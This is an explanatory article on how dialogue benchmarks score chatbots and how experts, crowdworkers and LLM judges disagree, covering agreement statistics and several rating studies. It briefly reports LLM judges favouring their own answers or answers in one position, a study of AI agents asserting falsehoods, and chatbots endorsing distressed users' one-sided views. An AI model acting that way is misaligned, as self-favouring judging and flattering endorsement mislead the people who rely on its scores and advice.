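# Bias from expert annotators and LLM judges in dialogue benchmarks

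## How conversations with chatbots are scored, and what counts as bias

A dialogue benchmark is a standard test for chatbots, which are programs that use large language models (LLMs) to hold conversations. Unlike tests of arithmetic or factual recall, most conversation tests have no answer key, because very different replies to the same message can all be good, so a person or a model has to judge them. The rater may be an expert annotator, who has professional training in the subject of the conversation or in building chatbots; a crowdworker, who is paid to rate replies online and needs no such training; or an ordinary user. Since 2023, the rater has often been an LLM judge, which is an LLM prompted to score or compare chatbots' replies.

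Human annotators and LLM judges can both shift scores systematically. A specialist may mark every reply more harshly than a layperson would, and an LLM judge may favour long answers or answers it wrote itself. How much harm this does depends on how a benchmark scores conversations and how readers interpret the scores.

### From conversation to score

The benchmark MT-Bench, introduced in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), uses user messages written in advance. It has 80 questions of two turns each, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. In one question, the first turn requests a travel blog post about Hawaii. The second tells the chatbot to rewrite its answer with every sentence starting with the letter A, regardless of what it wrote the first time. An LLM judge can score each reply out of 10 or choose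 between the replies of two chatbots. When replies are scored, a chatbot's result is the mean of its 160 scores.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a public website where visitors type whatever they like, receive replies from two anonymous models, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It had about 240,000 votes by January 2024, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above 3 million. Visitors may keep chatting before they vote, but in the early data the average conversation had only 1.3 turns.

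HealthBench, from OpenAI, consists of 5,000 realistic health conversations, some only one message long. Each ends with a user message, and the chatbot under test writes the next reply. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric, which is a list of criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The reply's score is the total points for the criteria it meets divided by the total positive points available, with negative scores counted as 0. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician whose haemophilia patient's blood pressure keeps falling after a joint bleed. A reply earns 10 points for an instruction in its first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluid resuscitation and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. A reply that only mentioned fluids,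 and never directed the user to emergency help, earned 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, so its score is 0.

Fixed user turns make chatbots easy to compare, but they don't change in response to the chatbot's answers. The second MT-Bench question stays the same however bad the first answer was, and in a longer HealthBench conversation the chatbot must continue from earlier replies that it might never have given. *TurnFlow* (2026) argues that user turns should respond to what the tested model has just written. One way to do this without recruiting people is to have another LLM play the user, as in *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), where a separate judge scores every turn and decides whether the simulated user reached its goal. This adds a possible source of error, because the assistant's scores depend on the simulated user behaving reasonably. *ToolTurns* (2026) therefore adds a further LLM judge that rates the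 simulated user, for instance on whether its messages respond to what the assistant said.

How much of the conversation the rater reads also matters. When Zheng and colleagues split the two turns of MT-Bench across separate prompts, their judge, GPT-4, had trouble locating the earlier reply that the second question referred to. Putting the full conversations from both chatbots being compared into one prompt largely fixed this.

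The rater's verdict can take several forms. Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, applied four of them to one collection of 400 conversations, averaging about 30 turns, between students and four chatbots:

| Format | What the rater gives | How it becomes a chatbot's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likert rating of the conversation | A score from 1 to 5 for the whole dialogue | Mean over dialogues |
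| Likert rating of each turn | A score from 1 to 5 for every reply | Mean over all replies |
| Pairwise comparison | The better of two dialogues, or neither | Shares of wins, ties and losses |
| Behaviour labels | Yes or no for every reply, e.g. "contradicts itself" | Share of replies with that behaviour |

A rubric like HealthBench's resembles the behaviour labels, except that the criteria differ from one conversation to the next and carry weights.

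Chiang and colleagues chose pairwise votes because a large and changing public is unlikely to share one grading scale. They rank the chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes. The model gives each chatbot a strength and sets the probability that A beats B at 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are their strengths. If A's strength is 1 higher than B's, A has about a 73% chance of winning. The formula uses only the difference between strengths, so the ranking doesn't show whether the chatbots as a group are good or bad.

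Pairwise choices can also look more decisive than the evidence behind them. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of deliberately close replies and score each reply separately out of 10. The separate scores differed by an average of 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, with no significant overall difference. Yet both judges regularly picked winners when comparing the replies directly.

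### Random error and bias

Yagubyan ran each of those comparisons 50 times per judge. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict for that pair. Some of this variation may come from answer order, which Yagubyan shuffled between runs. The pairs were also close, which probably makes a judge look less stable than it would in ordinary use. Repetition reduced the instability, and a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict with 95% probability on average.

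Random error shrinks as more ratings are averaged. If independent ratings scatter around the right value with a standard deviation of 1 point, the mean of 100 ratings is typically off by about 0.1 points, and the mean of 10,000 by about 0.01. Collecting more ratings does not reduce bias. If a judge adds 0.3 points to every long answer, it still adds 0.3 points after 10,000 ratings, and the larger sample makes the wrong score look more precise.

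Rerunning an LLM judge shows its usual verdict, which may be wrong. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point out that a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict on every run. They tested LLM judges and found that two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were almost perfectly consistent between runs but clearly favoured answers in one position.

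### Biased relative to what?

A bias is a departure from a target, and dialogue benchmarks have different targets. Arena votes record what users prefer when they vote, while HealthBench rubrics record what physicians consider a good reply. A physician who marks down a friendly, confident answer for omitting a warning may predict patients' preferences poorly but judge medical quality accurately. Whether that physician is biased depends on which of the two the benchmark is supposed to measure.

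Neither target is the same as what later helps the user. To measure that, researchers have to follow what happens after the conversation. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a deployment by OpenAI and the healthcare provider Penda Health, in which clinicians with an LLM tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors in care don't directly measure patients' recovery, but they are much closer to it than a rating of a transcript is.

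The ranking of LLM judges can change with the type of label they are compared against. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 LLM judges by their agreement with the labels of several datasets. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench, whose labels record human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. Strong agreement with human preferences is therefore weak evidence for using a model to judge correctness.

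A judge can also correctly apply a scoring rule that measures the wrong thing. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) studied falsehoods that AI agents asserted, but its scoring counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. This mismatch was correlated with the condition under test, so it biased the comparison instead of adding noise. Three capable judges reproduced the problem under the same scoring rule, so a stronger model would not have helped.

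### Statistics of agreement

Most checks on a judge compare its ratings with a reference, which is either one person's rating or the pooled rating of several people. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it does not correct for matches that would occur by chance, and it can change a lot depending on whether ties count.

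Cohen's kappa corrects for chance. With Pₒ as the observed agreement and Pₑ as the agreement expected if each rater handed out labels at random in their usual proportions,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Suppose two raters check 100 replies for safety and each flags 5, but they flag only 2 of the same replies. They agree on 94 replies. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so kappa is only about 0.37. If each rater had flagged half of the replies, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* discusses how kappa depends on how common each label is. For this reason, *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw percentages beside the chance-corrected figures. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues report 85% agreement and a kappa of about 0.48. Their percentage leaves out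 the items that people called ties, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between raters as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can treat a gap between 1 and 5 as worse than a gap between 4 and 5. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives the usual interpretation, in which 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports tentative conclusions and anything lower is poor. A value of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree systematically.

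The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an overall mean, the true difference of the thing rated, a constant bias of the rater, and noise. For chatbots, the ICC is then the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between them. It has two main versions:

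- Absolute agreement = chatbot variance / (chatbot variance + rater variance + noise variance)
- Consistency = chatbot variance / (chatbot variance + noise variance)

The consistency version leaves out each rater's constant bias, so a clear gap between the two values suggests that some raters are stricter than others.

### A strict rater and a partial one

Leniency is a rater's tendency to score everything higher than other raters do. Suppose three raters score four chatbots on a five-point scale, and each figure below is a mean over enough conversations to make noise negligible.

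| Chatbot | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| B | 4.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| C | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 3.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Rater 2 scores everything exactly one point below Rater 1, so both rank the chatbots A, B, C, D with identical gaps, and the consistency ICC is a perfect 1. The other measures all indicate poor agreement. Percentage agreement is 0 because the raters never give the same score. The variance between chatbots is 0.067 and the variance between the two raters' averages is 0.5, so the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.067/0.567, or about 0.12. Alpha, with squared differences, is −0.46.

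The ICC is low partly because the chatbots' scores are close together. If Rater 1 had given the chatbots 5, 4, 3 and 2, and Rater 2 had again scored each one point lower, the absolute-agreement ICC would have been 0.77.

Rater 3 gives three of the four chatbots the same scores as Rater 1 but scores D 0.7 points higher, which moves it from last place to first. The average difference between the two raters is still less than 0.2 points. An LLM judge can distort a ranking in this way if it overrates its own answers, a tendency known as self-preference. Comparing the two ICCs does not reveal the bias either, because both are −0.06. Liljequist and colleagues include any bias that varies between subjects (here, chatbots) in the noise term, and favouritism is such a bias. The low value does indicate a problem, but identifying it requires comparing the raters' scores for each chatbot.

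Differences in strictness can reverse a ranking when raters score different chatbots. If Rater 1 scores only chatbot D and Rater 2 only chatbot A, the worst chatbot beats the best by 3.8 to 3.4. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes, in a different setting, that a constant difference between raters matters little for picking the top of a ranking but a great deal for selecting whatever reaches a set score. Correlations can be high even when a judge is uniformly strict, so *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning, reports them alongside the average size of the gap between judge and human grades and their agreement on pass or fail. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reports both alpha and a correlation of rankings. The two were nearly identical, which suggests that its three LLM judges disagreed about which answers were better, not only about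 how strictly to mark.

Chatbot Arena provides a real example of voters' strictness changing over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; such votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share also rose among repeat voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address, so a change in who was voting cannot fully explain the increase. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

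The drift therefore didn't undermine the rankings in that period, but "both are bad" rates from 2023 and 2024 can't be compared directly. Because the drift affected nearly all models alike, Chen and colleagues could estimate each model's monthly drift from the other models' pairs and subtract it. That cut the average rise per model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

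## Do experts, students and crowdworkers rate the same conversations differently?

Different groups often score the same conversation differently but can still rank chatbots in almost the same order. Both results appeared early in research on the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built chatbots for spoken social conversation. In *Conversational AI*, Ram, Prasad and colleagues (2018) reported a correlation of 0.93 between the chatbot rankings of ordinary Alexa users and those of Amazon employees who served as judges.

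Finch and Choi (2020), in *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation*, compared ratings of individual conversations instead. They took 100 conversations that Alexa users had rated from 1 to 5, with 20 at each score, and one of the authors, who had over three years of experience in dialogue research, rated them again. The expert was harsher, averaging 2.4 against the users' 3.0, and gave only 3 conversations a 5. Cohen's kappa was 0.13, so the expert and the user gave the same score to about 30 of the 100 conversations. When Finch and Choi reduced the scores to low (1 or 2) and high (3 to 5), kappa rose only to 0.22, or agreement on about 60 conversations. If the expert and users had differed only in strictness, they could have agreed on as many as 84.

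These findings are compatible because a ranking averages many conversations per chatbot, so disagreements about single conversations can cancel out. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, saw the same pattern among crowdworkers who chose between the replies of ten chatbots. The crowdworkers' agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) between 0.1 and 0.5, but their choices still produced a statistically significant ranking. Disagreements don't cancel out if one group consistently rates a chatbot more favourably than other groups do.

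Finch and Choi drew a stronger conclusion from their low kappa. They argue that a social chat has no set task, so only the person who took part can say whether it succeeded, and an outside rater can at best guess. Their case study gives this limited support because its only expert differed from the users in knowledge and also had not taken part in the chats.

The instructions given to raters may also affect their scores. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) report that all Alexa users, who said how they felt about speaking with the chatbot again, gave an average rating of 3. Alexa users whom Amazon recruited to rate how engaging the chatbots were gave an average of 2.4. The two groups rated different conversations, which could explain some of the gap, but Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that people rate more harshly when they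 scrutinize a chatbot. If so, some of experts' apparent strictness could come from the task rather than their expertise.

### Four groups rate four chatbots

Finch, Finch and Choi (2023) ran a fuller comparison in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, using the 400 conversations from *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. The experts were developers of a university chatbot who hadn't worked on any of the four chatbots tested. The crowdworkers had good records on earlier jobs. The two student groups attended the same university, but only one had chatted with the bots, which helps separate the effect of chatting with them from the effect of expertise.

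| Group | Raters | Took part in the chats | Conversations rated from 1 to 5 | Pairwise comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot developers | 3 | No | 177 | 72 |
| Participating students | 46 | Yes | 400 | 200 |
| Outside students | 8 | No | 228 | 193 |
| Crowdworkers | 32 | No | 400 | 192 |

Every group judged the same eight qualities, including relevance, consistency and overall quality. The groups agreed poorly on individual conversations. For Likert ratings of overall quality, Krippendorff's alpha between groups ranged from 0.23 to 0.51, well below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. The highest value was between the developers and the outside students.

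Much of this disagreement was between individuals rather than groups, since crowdworkers agreed with each other about as little as they agreed with the other groups. For overall quality, alpha was 0.29 between two crowdworkers who rated the same conversation. Between crowdworkers and the other groups, it was 0.23 with participating students, 0.27 with outside students and 0.33 with developers.

Finch and colleagues compared effect sizes to find out whether the groups would reach different conclusions about the chatbots. For Likert ratings they used Cohen's d, which is the difference between two chatbots' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. Scoring every chatbot one point higher leaves d unchanged, so constant leniency doesn't affect the comparison. To compare two groups, they calculated each group's d for all six pairs of chatbots and averaged the absolute differences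 between the groups' values.

For many qualities, the developers' effect sizes differed from those of the other groups by more than 0.4. On single conversations, however, the developers had agreed with the other groups at least as well as those groups agreed with each other. Finch and colleagues suggest that developers gave more extreme scores when they disagreed with the other raters.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Two raters score five conversations with each of two chatbots:

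| Rater | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y | Cohen's d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student | 4, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 3, 3, 3 | 0.80 |
| Developer | 4, 4, 3, 4, 3 | 3, 4, 3, 1, 1 | 1.17 |

The raters give identical scores to eight of the ten conversations, and their alpha of 0.5 is near the top of the range Finch and colleagues found between groups. But the developer's two very low scores widen the gap between the chatbots' average scores from 0.4 to 1.2 points and raise the effect size, d, by 0.37.

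In the actual data, the developers found larger differences between chatbots than any other group. More extreme scores may not fully explain this. Two developers who rated the same conversation also agreed with each other more than two crowdworkers did. If the developers' ratings contained less random scatter, the standard deviation would be smaller and d larger.

Three developers, all from one project, are too few to show how chatbot developers generally behave. They rated about 44 conversations per chatbot, which gives each d a standard error of roughly 0.2. The measure averages absolute differences, so random errors can't cancel out, and with samples of this size, developers and crowdworkers with identical standards could still differ by up to about 0.2. Differences above 0.4 are less likely to be due to chance, but one developer's habits could contribute a lot to them. The study is evidence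 that a few developers' ratings can make chatbots look further apart, but it is weaker evidence that expertise generally has this effect.

### Why Likert ratings held up better

All the groups except the developers produced similar Likert results. Their effect sizes rarely differed by more than 0.2, and much of that difference could be noise. Every group rated all four chatbots, so differences in strictness did little to distort the Likert comparisons. Pairwise choices varied more between groups, which is a little surprising because Chatbot Arena uses pairwise votes specifically to avoid relying on a shared grading scale.

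Finch and colleagues don't identify a cause. One possibility is that a pairwise choice turns a slight preference into a full win, as it did for the LLM judges in Yagubyan's experiment. Groups with slightly different tastes could then produce quite different win rates. The comparison between formats is also imperfect, because the pairwise results use Cohen's h, which compares two win rates after a mathematical transformation, and a difference of 0.2 in h may not mean the same as 0.2 in d. On single conversations, neither format was clearly more consistent.

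Taking part in the conversation had no obvious effect on agreement about overall quality. Alpha was 0.28 between the two student groups and about the same between outside students and crowdworkers. On consistency (whether a chatbot contradicted itself), the outside students and crowdworkers compared the chatbots most similarly. Finch and colleagues think people judge such qualities more objectively when they aren't emotionally attached to the chat. This qualifies Finch and Choi's earlier argument, since participants may be the best judges of whether a chat was enjoyable but not of whether the chatbot contradicted itself.

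The four chatbots date from 2021 or earlier, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models. Finch and colleagues recommend against using developers to find out what laypeople would think of a chatbot, and that advice is less dated.

### Experts and crowdworkers judge empathy

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compared how experts, crowdworkers and LLMs judged empathy in 200 text conversations in which one side described a problem and the other offered support. The supporters were all human, so the scores do not measure chatbots' empathy. In one of the four datasets, the partner who described the problem was not human.

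Each of the four datasets supplied 50 conversations and had its own framework, or set of questions, with 21 questions (components) in total. Empathetic Dialogues has three, including whether a response showed an understanding of the other person's feelings. EPITOME also has three, about warmth, exploring the person's experience and communicating an understanding of it. Perceived Empathy has nine, such as how far a response would make the person feel validated. Lend an Ear has six, three of which describe possible faults: giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing the other person's emotions.

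The three experts co-wrote the paper. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third was a junior scholar who had trained with one of them. Each answered every question about every conversation in the relevant dataset, 1,050 ratings in total. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the same, and Kumar and colleagues used Gemini for their main comparisons. They took crowdworkers' ratings for three of the datasets from the original studies and recruited 150 crowdworkers themselves for Lend an Ear.

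They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalizes disagreements by the square of their size, so that a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. The median across components was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and Gemini, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives the last figure as 0.20, but the values for the individual components have a median of 0.33.) Agreement varied widely between components:

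| Component | Between experts | Experts and crowdworkers | Experts and Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth or concern (EPITOME) | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Exploring the person's experience (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Communicating understanding (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Making the person feel validated (Perceived Empathy) | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
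| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

Gemini's median doesn't show that it is better than an expert, because Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of the three experts' scores, which is usually less erratic than any one expert's. They also gave Gemini written guidance on empathic communication and three examples that experts had scored, which was much more help than most of the crowdworkers had. The high agreement therefore partly shows that Gemini could follow the experts' standard when it had examples.

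Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components. Three of the 21 describe faults, so a higher rating on those is less favorable, but crowdworkers were still more generous on at least 15 of the other 18. One supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts saw this as dismissing the other person's emotions, because it treated a personal trouble as something everyone goes through. Of four crowdworkers, one agreed with the experts, one thought the remark validated the person's emotions, one thought it encouraged the person to say more, and one thought it demonstrated understanding.

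Kumar and colleagues think that crowdworkers may reward good intentions where experts look at the wording. Crowdworkers may also have put in less effort. An experiment in *Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) makes this second explanation plausible. Crowdworkers rated replies from 40 conversations about film recommendations, with varying amounts of the earlier conversation visible. Raters who saw none of it called more replies relevant, probably because they had no evidence against them. Agreement on relevance rose from a kappa of 0.53 with no earlier conversation to 0.70 with all of it. A crowdworker who skims a long conversation might become lenient in the same way, although the experiment did not test how carefully raters read.

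Kumar and colleagues conclude that training crowdworkers doesn't close the gap with experts, because EPITOME's crowdworkers had up to an hour of training and still fell short of the experts on exploring the person's experience. On EPITOME's other two components, however, the trained crowdworkers agreed with the experts at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. EPITOME's questions differ from those in the other datasets, so these results don't prove that the training worked, but they are a poor basis for concluding that training can't help.

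Crowdworkers also differ from one another. Łajewska and Balog (2023), in *Towards Filling the Gap in Conversational Search*, studied a different task, in which trained PhD students and several pools of crowdworkers highlighted the parts of a passage that answer a question. On a scale from 0 to 1, overlap with the PhD students' highlights averaged 0.36 for regular workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 0.54 for workers with the site's "master" qualification.

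### Are the lay raters wrong?

Kumar and colleagues write that crowdworkers "distort evaluations of empathy", which treats the experts' ratings as better. The three experts, two of whom had trained together, agreed closely with each other. This shows that they apply a common standard, but not that the standard matches what comforts people.

The Perceived Empathy dataset allows a more direct test, because the people who had described their problems also rated how the responses made them feel. On the six components with such ratings, the annotators estimated how a response would make that person feel. The crowdworkers' scores agreed better with the person's own ratings (a median weighted kappa of 0.33) than the experts' scores did (0.11).

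Kumar and colleagues suspect that this closeness is partly artificial. Support recipients mostly used the top three points of the seven-point scale, perhaps out of politeness, and crowdworkers were generous too. Two lenient groups can get a higher weighted kappa than a lenient group and a strict one, even if they disagree about which responses were best. A measure that ignores leniency, such as the consistency version of the ICC, would help to separate shared leniency from real agreement. The result makes it hard to call crowdworkers wrong merely because they differ from experts, but without such a measure it doesn't show that crowdworkers understand recipients better.

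Kumar and colleagues are more cautious in their recommendations than in their remark about distortion. They advise researchers to measure how well experts agree on each question before holding an LLM judge to their standard, and to refine questions on which experts disagree. They also say that expert ratings should not serve as ground truth, because experts can reasonably disagree. By the same reasoning, when crowdworkers show low agreement with experts, researchers have reason to find out what each group is responding to, but the disagreement counts as crowdworker error only if there is an independent reason to trust the experts on that question.

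### Experts and users on more recent chatbots

Experts are not always harder on chatbots than users are. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 laypeople and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions from a public mental health forum. For each question, they rated one answer by a therapist and one by ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama, without being told in advance that any came from an LLM. Both groups rated the LLMs' answers higher on clarity, respect, encouragement and overall liking. The therapists also rated the LLMs' answers as more professionally acceptable. The evidence from the therapists is weaker, because most of their results lose significance under a strict correction for multiple tests and a forum answer may not represent a therapist's best work.

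High ratings didn't make either group want to rely on LLMs. About three quarters of the laypeople preferred to seek help from a human therapist, and 70% of the therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend an LLM for the kind of advice given in a therapy session. Experts and laypeople can therefore agree on which text reads better and still both care more about something else.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found a clearer difference when they looked for a specific behaviour, endorsement. This includes agreeing with the user's explanation of events or moral judgement of other people. They had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts as a friend, as a therapist or with no assigned role. Across 8,930 answers, two LLM judges found more endorsement from the "friend" than from the "therapist". Chi and colleagues worry that such agreement could reinforce a distressed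 person's one-sided view of a conflict.

Ninety-four laypeople rated 90 of the answers, and two expert annotators from a university counselling programme rated 60 of them. Both groups used versions of the same rubric. Both experts marked endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters spotted it in 18 of those (60%). With so few instances, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%. When both experts saw no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Laypeople rated the friend's and therapist's answers almost equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

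The missed endorsements are better evidence of lay error than Kumar and colleagues' results, since both groups had to judge whether a defined behaviour was present, and both experts had recognized it in the 30 instances. But endorsement was also hard for the experts, whose weighted kappa was only 0.40. The average lay score agreed with the average expert score about equally well, at 0.41, although averaging raises the second figure. The similar helpfulness ratings are not errors, because Chi and colleagues measure helpfulness and endorsement separately and note that agreeing with someone who really has been treated unfairly can be appropriate. They did not follow users to see whether endorsement made the users' distress worse.

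Sometimes each group knows things that the other can't. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026) studied the advice that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two specialist chatbots, Ruth and Aimee, gave for people whose partners use technology to spy on or harass them. Researchers with experience in clinics for survivors graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and safety, and found 81% of them ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete. Then 114 survivors rated a selection of the answers for how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. For every chatbot, survivors reported at least some confidence in 72% or more of their ratings.

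The survivors' ratings did not differ significantly between answers the experts considered perfect and the rest. The experts considered only 22 answers perfect, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. But Prakash and colleagues ran the survey because they never expected the experts to be able to measure how usable the advice was.

The survivors' written comments support this choice. When GPT-4o advised someone to get a separate phone plan, one survivor objected that their spouse paid the bills and that asking for a new plan could start an argument. An expert reading the answer could not have known this. But none of the four chatbots warned that spyware can survive a factory reset on some phones, and a survivor who didn't already know this might confidently follow the incomplete advice.

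## How far experts agree with one another

Benchmarks that rely on experts usually hire only a few. If other equally qualified experts would have scored the same replies differently, a chatbot's result depends partly on which experts were hired.

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how far three certified psychiatrists agreed when scoring replies from LLMs. The researchers wrote messages from imaginary users about problems such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations, drinking and ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages with a single reply, for 360 replies in total. In a 90-minute calibration session, the psychiatrists reviewed the rating scales and discussed practice examples. Each then worked alone, scoring every reply from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors without knowing which model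 had written it. The researchers interviewed each psychiatrist afterwards.

| Factor | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | 0.406 |
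| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.556 |

By the convention that Jafari and colleagues use, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every single-rater value is well below that.

### Strictness or a different ranking?

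These ICCs measure absolute agreement, so differences in strictness between raters lower them. Jafari and colleagues don't report the consistency version, which ignores those differences, but their figures allow a rough estimate. On boundaries, the variance between the three raters' averages is 0.82. If each rater's scores have a standard deviation between 0.6 and 1 point, removing that 0.82 from the total variance would raise the ICC from 0.087 to between 0.16 and 0.29. On correctness, the variance between the averages is only 0.08, and the same calculation would raise the ICC from 0.204 to no more than 0.25.

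Differences in strictness therefore explain much of the poor agreement on boundaries but very little of it on correctness. Even without those differences, the psychiatrists would agree poorly on both factors about which replies were better. Clinicians in other studies also disagree about how to rank items. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), the median agreement between clinicians' rankings of clinical notes was between 0.38 and 0.57 on Kendall's tau, a measure that strictness doesn't affect. If there were no ties, two clinicians put about 70% to 80% of pairs of notes in the same order, compared with 50% by guessing.

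Krippendorff's alpha on boundaries was −0.203. A negative alpha can mean that when one psychiatrist scored a reply high, the others scored it low, which is how Jafari and colleagues interpret it, but a constant gap in strictness can also make alpha negative. They also point out that Rater C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that Rater A had given a 4. That is close to the 92% of all replies that Rater C gave a 2, so Rater C's score depended very little on Rater A's.

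Jafari and colleagues write that disagreement was highest on suicide and self-harm, but in their table it was slightly higher on hallucinations. Scores deviated by an average of 0.602 points on replies about hallucinations, 0.598 on suicidal thoughts and 0.566 on self-harm. With about 36 replies per topic, the difference between the first two is negligible. Disagreement was lowest on ADHD, at 0.461. The gap between ADHD and suicide is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but a low p-value is easier to get when comparing topics near opposite ends of a list of ten. Seven of the ten most disputed replies did concern suicide or self-harm. It's reasonable to conclude that suicide was among the most disputed topics, but not that it was the most disputed.

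### Three clinical outlooks

Jafari and colleagues infer from the interviews that each psychiatrist had a distinct outlook. Rater A put safety first and generally passed a reply that avoided direct harm. Rater B cared most about whether the user would seek help, and considered a safe but cold reply a failure. Rater C emphasized cultural context and the chatbot's ignorance of the user's circumstances. On boundaries, Rater C gave high scores only to replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional, while Rater A was satisfied if a reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

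Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is principled and that better rubrics, more calibration or discussion of disputed replies wouldn't resolve it. They argue that a psychiatrist would have to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy to reach agreement, and that long discussions might only produce conformity.

A simpler explanation for some of the disagreement may be the wording of the boundaries scale. A reply scores 2 if it has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans, and 4 if it states its role clearly and recommends professional care when needed. Many replies could fit neither description, such as one that has no disclaimer, diagnoses nothing and suggests seeing a doctor. Rater C could give that reply a 2 for the missing disclaimer, while Rater A gives it a 4 for the referral.

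Asking separate yes-or-no questions about disclaimers, diagnosis and referral would probably remove much of this disagreement. The psychiatrists might still disagree about how much a missing disclaimer matters, but the benchmark's designers could then set its weight openly instead of leaving each rater to choose one privately.

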